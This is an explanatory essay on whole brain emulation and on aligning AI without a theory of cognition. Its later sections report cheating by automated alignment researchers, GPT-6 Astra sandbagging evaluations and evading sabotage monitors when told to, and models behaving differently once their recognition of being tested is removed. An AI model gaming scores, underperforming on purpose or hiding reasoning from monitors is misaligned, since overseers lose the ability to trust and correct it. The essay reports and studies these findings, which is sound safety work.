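Most of the animal recordings come from calcium imaging, in which a neuron glows when it has been active. The microscopes typically take one to 30 pictures a second, but some fly neurons can fire more than 200 times a second, so the pictures miss individual firings.

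The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware or algorithms. One team's work on the worm suggests how much data is missing. The team trained networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. It estimated that predicting 180 time steps instead of 20 would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, and even that model would have no senses or body.

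### What the fly models have shown

The fly is the most advanced case. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the connectome of a female fly's brain. They set the strength of each connection by a very simple rule:

strength = ± number of synapses × W

The sign depends on whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits its targets, and W is a single number for the whole brain. The researchers chose W so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons made a motor neuron for the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum. They adjusted nothing else, and 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming agreed with experiments on real flies.

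This is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, but the tests covered two well-studied circuits. The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out the direct electrical links between neurons and most slow chemical signals. It also has no way to store a memory like the one a real male fly forms when a female rejects him.

It also had no body. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for a review by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), discloses that Shiu, one of the co-authors, holds shares in Eon. The 91% result comes from the earlier tests and doesn't measure how well an embodied fly behaves. Realistic movement alone would not show that the brain model works, because another group had already trained an ordinary artificial network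 to make a simulated fly walk and fly like a real one. A better test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in living flies, then compare how their behaviour changes.

Newer maps should make such tests easier. Shiu's model covers only the brain, but a connectome of about 166,000 neurons, released in 2025, covers a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

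### One scan per brain

Mapping synapses destroys the brain, so researchers get only one attempt per person. They cannot stain the tissue for another protein if they later find that they needed to.

Imaging a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 × 10^21 bytes) of data. At that resolution, each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 image points, and the brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The total assumes two bytes per point. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging the brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

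The memo's figure of 190,000 microscope-years for electron microscopes is reasonably close. But the memo scales that figure up from a mouse brain it describes as already scanned, and nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain at that resolution.

Expansion microscopy may be faster. A gel swells the tissue to many times its original width, so that cheaper light microscopes can distinguish synapses, and stains can show which proteins each synapse contains. In 2025 one team used it to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours. At that rate a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The memo's figure of 16,000 is a target that assumes a microscope 56 times faster. Such a microscope exists, but so far it works only at a resolution too coarse for tracing every neuron.

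### From wiring to activity

Even with a complete map, researchers would still have to work out what each connection does. In the worm, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes than the wiring suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

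Recording activity without interfering is often not enough to determine how much one neuron affects another. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B, which always fire together and raise its activity by 6 units. A might contribute 5 and B 1, or each might contribute 3, and the only way to tell is to interfere, for example by switching A off. In the fly, 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so about 2 million would need testing if neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. The worm results are a reason to doubt that assumption.

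Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be possible, and they doubt it will be possible in mice for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals, where researchers can measure both the brain's structure and its activity, to learn how one determines the other, and then applying this to maps of larger brains. Emulating a human brain therefore depends on a theory of neurons that carries over from one species to another, which nobody has yet.

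### The rules by which synapses change

Most current brain models keep synapse strengths fixed as they were at one moment, so a human emulation built this way could not form new memories.

For an emulation to learn, modellers would need the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours and weeks. These changes are hard to observe because the methods that show synapses in enough detail also destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to record the same synapse twice.

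Small mistakes in the rules could also add up. If a synapse should grow stronger by 1% a day and the copy's version grows by 1.1%, it will be more than 40% too strong after a year. Real synapses have mechanisms that limit such drift, but a copy would have to reproduce those correctly too. Sedatives and lack of sleep impair memory by disturbing the same chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after years on a drug, which would be a serious defect in someone chosen for their good judgement.

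One way to find the rules is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and examine them at different times. By the memo's estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed to find the rules.

### How AI speeds up brain maps

AI has helped most with tracing, which means deciding which points in a stack of images belong to the same neuron. A single mistake can join two cells or cut one in half, so people check the software's results. In an early fly project, published in 2018, tracing took about 11 hours of human work per neuron. FlyWire, the project behind the connectome that Shiu used, used AI for the first pass and cut this to 19 minutes.

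Human neurons are larger and more complicated. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron even after AI had traced it. At that rate, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million people working full-time for a year.

In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, a co-author of the 2025 review, explains why he no longer finds the idea absurd. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking the traces in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks a team could map the whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Besides expansion microscopy, he relies on two advances:

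- PATHFINDER, an AI tool from Google Research, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.
- The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to make neurons produce different combinations of 18 proteins. Antibodies then stain each neuron with its own colour code, and software can match pieces of one cell across a gap.

His figure is a demanding forecast. It works out at about $1.40 per neuron, whereas recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. At the zebrafish rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. The colour codes may also be hard to use for a human emulation, since the viruses have to reach neurons throughout a living brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* shows costs falling to about $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price a human connectome would still cost $86 billion, about 20 times the memo's estimate of $4 billion for the scan alone. The difference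 shows how much the memo relies on future AI to do the tracing almost for free.

### The computers for one emulation

For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The memo uses a more exact figure from their data files, and nearly all of it comes from the synapses:

- 170 trillion synapses × 80,000 FLOP/s each = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 86 billion neurons × 3.45 million FLOP/s each = 0.03 × 10^19 FLOP/s

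The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s on this kind of work, because its faster circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers don't suit the brain's irregular wiring. So one emulation running at human speed needs

1.4 × 10^19 ÷ (67 × 10^12) ≈ 209,000 chips

Much of that computing is unnecessary. The model updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although cortical neurons fire only about one to five times a second on average. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, and storing numbers less precisely, reduces the requirement to about 5,000 chips, even after adding rules for learning. Memory then becomes the limit, because storing the synapses' roughly 3.5 petabytes of data requires about 44,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

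The memo's central estimate is 20,000 chips, within a range of 10,000 to 40,000. This estimate depends on deleting many of the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work without them. The memo's synapse count may also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues report 164 trillion for the neocortex alone, and estimates for the whole brain run as high as 1,000 trillion. With 1,000 trillion synapses, an emulation that kept them all would need roughly 260,000 chips.

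Hardware would not rule out a first emulation, because large AI companies could supply enough chips. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 chips, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They had to guess the wiring from MRI scans.

Cost and speed matter more for what emulations could do. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. The memo estimates that these chips could run an emulation at most about five times faster than a person. Each step of the model covers 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step. At a thousand times human speed, each step would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds, about a tenth of the time a signal takes to cross the network and return.

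This undermines the plan Salamon described in 2011, in which emulated researchers would use a four-year lead to do 4,000 years of thinking about AI safety. At five times human speed, they would get 20 years. Better chips or a simpler model could raise the speed, but a simpler model might be a less faithful copy.

### Emulation after AI

Salamon wanted emulated people to help design safe AI, but it now looks more likely that AI will come first and help build the first emulated people. The memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, while Schons expects a human emulation "in the next few decades". Those ranges overlap a little, but emulation would arrive first only if it went unusually well and AI progressed unusually slowly.

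Human-level AI could take over the tracing, the design of experiments and much of the theory. It could not make cells grow at once. The memo lists three stages that would have to follow mostly in sequence:

1. Work out how neurons respond and learn. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature.
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, to find out whether the method misses anything important.
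3. Scan a human brain, which takes several weeks for the chemical preparation alone, and thousands of microscopes if the imaging is to finish within a year.

The author estimates that emulating a human brain would take about six months if everything works the first time and the project can spend around $10 billion, but thinks more than a year is realistic. Even a year may be too short for anyone to trust the result. If a copy runs at five times human speed, the team would have to watch it for a year to find out whether its character stays stable over five years of its own time.

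By then AI systems would already be doing intellectual work, probably for far less than $40,000 an hour. Emulations could still be useful because they would have human values, but they would arrive after many of the decisions their advocates wanted them to influence had been made.

### Who still wants emulation

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accepts that AI is ahead of brain emulation and wants governments to halt AI development. He wants people to pursue uploading (emulating a person) as a safer route to greater intelligence. His proposal answers the objection about timing only if the halt lasts long enough for uploading to be developed.

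The memo considers a halt that has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation that takes T months to build. Bringing the emulation forward by a short time Δ raises the chance that it arrives before the collapse by about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The gain is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ ÷ (2.718 × T). The memo estimates that spending $100 million now would save about 0.3 months out of 12, so the gain is at most 0.9 percentage points.

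But the 12-month figure assumes help from AI systems close to human level. If governments stopped AI well before that point, as Soares wants, emulation might take 30 years. A halt with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 55% chance of lasting that long (0.98^30). Early research could then save years instead of days, so the memo's calculation does not refute his proposal. The difficulty with his proposal is political, because countries would have to keep the agreement for decades while AI chips and methods became cheaper.

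Other supporters think emulation would be worthwhile even if it arrived after AI. Schons first hoped it would make AI safer, but he is now less sure because AI is advancing so quickly. He still values it as a scientific instrument. Researchers could try treatments for mental illness on a model before testing them on animals or people, and change one part of an emulated brain while holding everything else constant.

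Even an emulated insect would be useful for these purposes. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could succeed within the decade. The project would also give researchers their first good evidence about which details of a brain an emulation can leave out.

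## Building minds before understanding them, and what it means for alignment

Whole brain emulation was a plan to build a mind without first understanding minds. Kurzweil, Hawkins, and the critics Allen and Greaves all expected the understanding to come first in AI. If they had been right, the builders of human-level AI would have had a theory of intelligence when they set its goals. Scaling let developers build AI systems without such a theory, so they now try to align systems whose workings they are still discovering. Safety researchers disagree about whether this can succeed without the theory.

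### What a theory would have told the builders

The theory would have let people find a system's goals, read them and change them, as they can with a hand-written chess program. Its code gives each piece a value, perhaps nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. A programmer who wants the program to guard its queen more carefully can raise the queen's value and predict roughly what will change. A network that learned chess by playing against itself may guard its queen just as well, but its developers can't point to the weights responsible. A theory wouldn't guarantee good goals, because the programmer could still choose a bad number.

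Few of the routes to human-level AI offered this much:

| Route | What the builders had to understand | What that would tell them about the system's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | The whole task | Nearly everything, since they wrote the goals |
| Kurzweil's models of brain regions | The principles of every region | A good deal, if those regions included the ones behind human motives |
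| Hawkins's cortical algorithm | One general way of learning | Little, because the algorithm does not determine what the machine learns to pursue |
| A copied brain circuit | How to reproduce its parts | Little |
| Whole brain emulation | How neurons and synapses behave | Little, though an accurate copy would keep a person's values |
| Trained network | The training method | Little |

Hawkins's plan would have left its builders in about the same position as today's developers, who understand gradient descent but not the algorithm it finds. Alignment needs more than a theory of learning, so Byrnes also studies the brain's innate drives. Copying the brain's circuits would have been worse, as Bostrom feared. Alignment lost less to scaling than it seems, because most brain-based routes never offered a theory of goals.

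### Soares's three obstacles

Nate Soares made the best-known argument that the lack of a working theory of cognition matters. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), he wrote that AI researchers once tried to develop such a theory, failed, and mostly gave up. He accepts that there is still plenty to learn about how trained networks solve problems, but objects that the fastest way to build more powerful networks teaches researchers little about this.

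He expects training to produce goals that nobody intended, and he compares it with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people did not end up wanting whatever food best serves that end. They want tasty food, with odd complications such as ice cream being good only when it is frozen. An AI might similarly come to care about things that merely went along with reward during training. Soares sees three obstacles to preventing this:

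1. Research that helps people aim an AI usually helps them make it more powerful too. Soares predicts that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would find a mess of coincidences and hacks. Tidying up the mess would improve the model's abilities before it showed anyone how to align it.
2. Officials could not tell real solutions from fake ones. One company might point out how rarely its AI says bad words, another that its AI has failed every test of deception, and a third that it will put AIs to work on alignment. Without a mature theory, a regulator has no solid grounds for refusing any of them.
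3. The theory has to work the first time it really matters. A town could test Bob, a would-be dictator, by giving him mock powers, but Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up. The trial reveals little about what he would do with an army. An AI with a real chance to seize power would also be in a situation that no safe test can fully reproduce.

Even an excellent theory can fail on the third point. For two centuries, Newton's mechanics agreed with almost everything scientists could measure, but an engineer who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss.

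Soares also describes what enough understanding would look like. Several independent teams could write small programs by hand that do parts of what networks have learned to do. They would find strange failures by reasoning about a system instead of by chance, and they would have competing theories about how larger systems will behave. Officials could then license the next step by following the scientists' consensus. He doubts this will happen in time, so he would rather stop and pursue other routes, such as uploading.

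### Learning by building

In the longest reply under the post, the commenter argues that building trained networks is not separate from understanding them, and uses the Wright brothers as an example. The brothers began with the published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and built a wind tunnel where they tested more than two hundred wing shapes. By the end of 1902 they had made over a thousand glides. They worked out how to steer because they had a glider good enough to practise on. A rule against improving gliders until someone had solved steering would have prevented this.

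The commenter also gives an example from training language models. An evaluator model answered a yes-or-no question about the text the model wrote, and training rewarded each "yes". But the evaluator read the text just before answering, and a "yes" in the text made it more likely to answer "yes". The trained model first became a little more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and eventually wrote only "yes".

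After finding the cause, the commenter ranked four remedies by how far anyone could trust them with a much more capable model. Stopping the training early came last, because by then the faulty reward has already shaped the model's behaviour. The commenter gained real knowledge of how training goes wrong from engineering, but only after the failure had happened. That failure was harmless and obvious to anyone who read the output. Soares is worried about failures that people would not notice until they could no longer correct them.

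The reply is stronger against Soares's preference for uploading. Nobody could check an emulated brain part by part either, so anyone who refuses to trust a complex system without a full theory of it should distrust emulations too. Soares has to trust an emulation on the grounds that human minds are familiar, which is reasonable but isn't a scientific theory of cognition.

Two other commenters disagreed about what people can learn from an AI's behaviour. One asked how people know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not hold them. The other answered that people can find out only by giving the system power or by understanding it deeply. This commenter argued that people know most humans care about each other because everyone has lived in other people's power, and that there is no such record for AI.

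### Full access to a microprocessor

Interpretability researchers try to supply the understanding afterwards, by reverse-engineering a network once training has produced it. They have an enormous advantage over neuroscientists, since they can read every weight, record all the activity, change anything they like and run the network again. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much such access is worth in the experiment that Carlsmith cited. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers with 3,510 transistors, and treated three video games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as its behaviours. They then analysed it with standard methods from neuroscience:

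| Method | What they found | Why it did not explain the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped every game, and some stopped only one | No transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Each helps with simple operations, such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few seemed strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five they showed is directly involved in setting it |
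| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity predicts another's | Some real connections | The method also missed real ones |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal | The matches are real but reveal little about how the chip carries out instructions |

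Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders form part of a unit that does arithmetic on command. None of the methods recovered that hierarchy. Jonas and Kording could recognise the misleading results only because they already knew how the chip worked, and nobody has a comparable understanding of the brain or of a language model.

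A complete wiring diagram and the known behaviour of each transistor were enough to simulate the chip perfectly, as advocates of emulation would expect, but the simulation did not explain how the chip works.

The test has limits. Jonas and Kording studied the chip only while it started up the games, so many of its functions were never used. They suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A designed chip may also be a poor guide to a trained network, though the network could be harder to understand because nobody organised it for human readers.

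### Tracing one answer through a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, developed methods specifically for language models and applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single artificial neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so they worked in three steps:

1. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. It has 30 million "features", few of which are active at once, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
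2. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, then discarded the weak influences.
3. They tested the resulting diagram by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

One prompt was "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

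Disabling a transistor shows only that something depended on it. Swapping Texas for California is much stronger evidence because it produced the specific new answer that the explanation predicted.

Most of the model's behaviour remains unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their substitute also leaves out how attention decides which words to combine. They warn that the method would quite likely miss a computation that mattered for safety, so a clean result would be weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a method detects a quarter of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to

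(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) went further in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, on a far smaller model with 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Chinchilla. They divided its weights into simple parts, about 10,000 of which were in use. On average, 205 of these mattered for any one token. When they wholly or partly removed the parts they judged unimportant for each token, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on the method of removal. At a loss of 3.02, the model typically gives the right token a probability of 4.9%, down from 6.7%. The reduced model did about as well as the original had after 8% to 27% of its training.

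That is a substantial loss, and the explanation broke down when the researchers searched hard for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant parts to remove. But they could also edit the weights by hand and get the change they intended in how the model predicts words for emotions. This is a small example of what Soares asked for, though in a model too weak to cause concern.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports using an interpretability result about the J-space to improve a model's behaviour. The researchers trained the model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. One result cannot refute Soares's prediction that such research will increase AI's power first, but in this case insight into a model's workings helped alignment directly.

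### Fixing failures without a full theory

Developers are working on alignment without waiting for interpretability to succeed. They test how models behave, train away the failures they find, and use other models to monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning that many systems write out before they answer. They have also begun to automate the research.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to correct in small models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Five copies worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. If a monitor approved the code, the copy trained the model for about half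 an hour, received a score and tried again. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that rises from 0.5 to 0.91, for example, closes 82% of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined several benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved all of them, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved scores on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen, and on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

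Twenty-eight human safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods. Anthropic reports that their proposals on deception closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the automated researchers' best methods. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while one automated run made more than 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore clearer evidence that repeated testing helps than that the automated researchers had better insight.

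In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Its method used just over 2,000 training examples.

These results are good evidence that people can correct known faults in a network without being able to explain it. They also partly answer Soares's point about fake solutions, since a hidden benchmark is a reasonable way to expose a method that only appears to work. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks already measure. They contrast these with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where a mistaken human judge could accept a wrong answer. Anthropic adds that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone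 to have built a benchmark for them.

The automated researchers sometimes cheated as well. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, including resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8's attempts still tend to show in its written reasoning. If future models stop revealing such attempts, people will have less reason to trust the research those models produce.

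### When written reasoning reveals less

A month later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes went undetected on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and thinks the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

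The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But this drop is less reassuring if the monitor may be missing more. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, 40 flags for Astra mean that it misbehaved 50 times. If the monitor now catches only 40%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade, so there is no particular reason to believe the worse case.

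Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. They worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

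Written reasoning, or chain of thought, gave developers a partial substitute for a theory, because they could read some of what a model was doing in plain language. This readability resulted from how they built and trained the models, and they could lose it by building them differently. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

### Whether tests on weaker systems carry over

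People who think safety can proceed without a full theory expect most lessons from current models to apply to future ones. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to larger models, and Sonnet 5's methods worked on a stronger model. These results are encouraging, but the differences between the models were fairly small. The larger models in the main study had at most 14 billion parameters, and none of the experiments gave a model a real opportunity to take power.

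Soares worries more about a change of situation than a change of size, and some evidence supports his concern. In some alignment tests, the lens used to find the J-space picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. Like Bob in his mock dictatorship, a model may behave well partly because the situation looks like a test.

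The same experiment suggests that people might need much less than a complete science of minds. If they could reliably detect when a model treats a situation as a test, and observe what it does without that recognition, they would have part of an answer to the problem of Bob, even if they didn't know how the model stores the capital of Texas. The lens isn't reliable enough for this yet. It captures the model's workspace only approximately, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

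How much understanding is enough also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. If AI systems gain power gradually and people can notice and undo each failure, engineers can learn as the Wright brothers did, from one glide to the next. If a single unnoticed failure could be permanent, engineers need to predict it, and testing alone is not enough for that. The two sides could learn a great deal from experiments in which researchers examine a model's internal workings, predict a failure that no test has yet shown, and then check whether it appears in a more capable successor.
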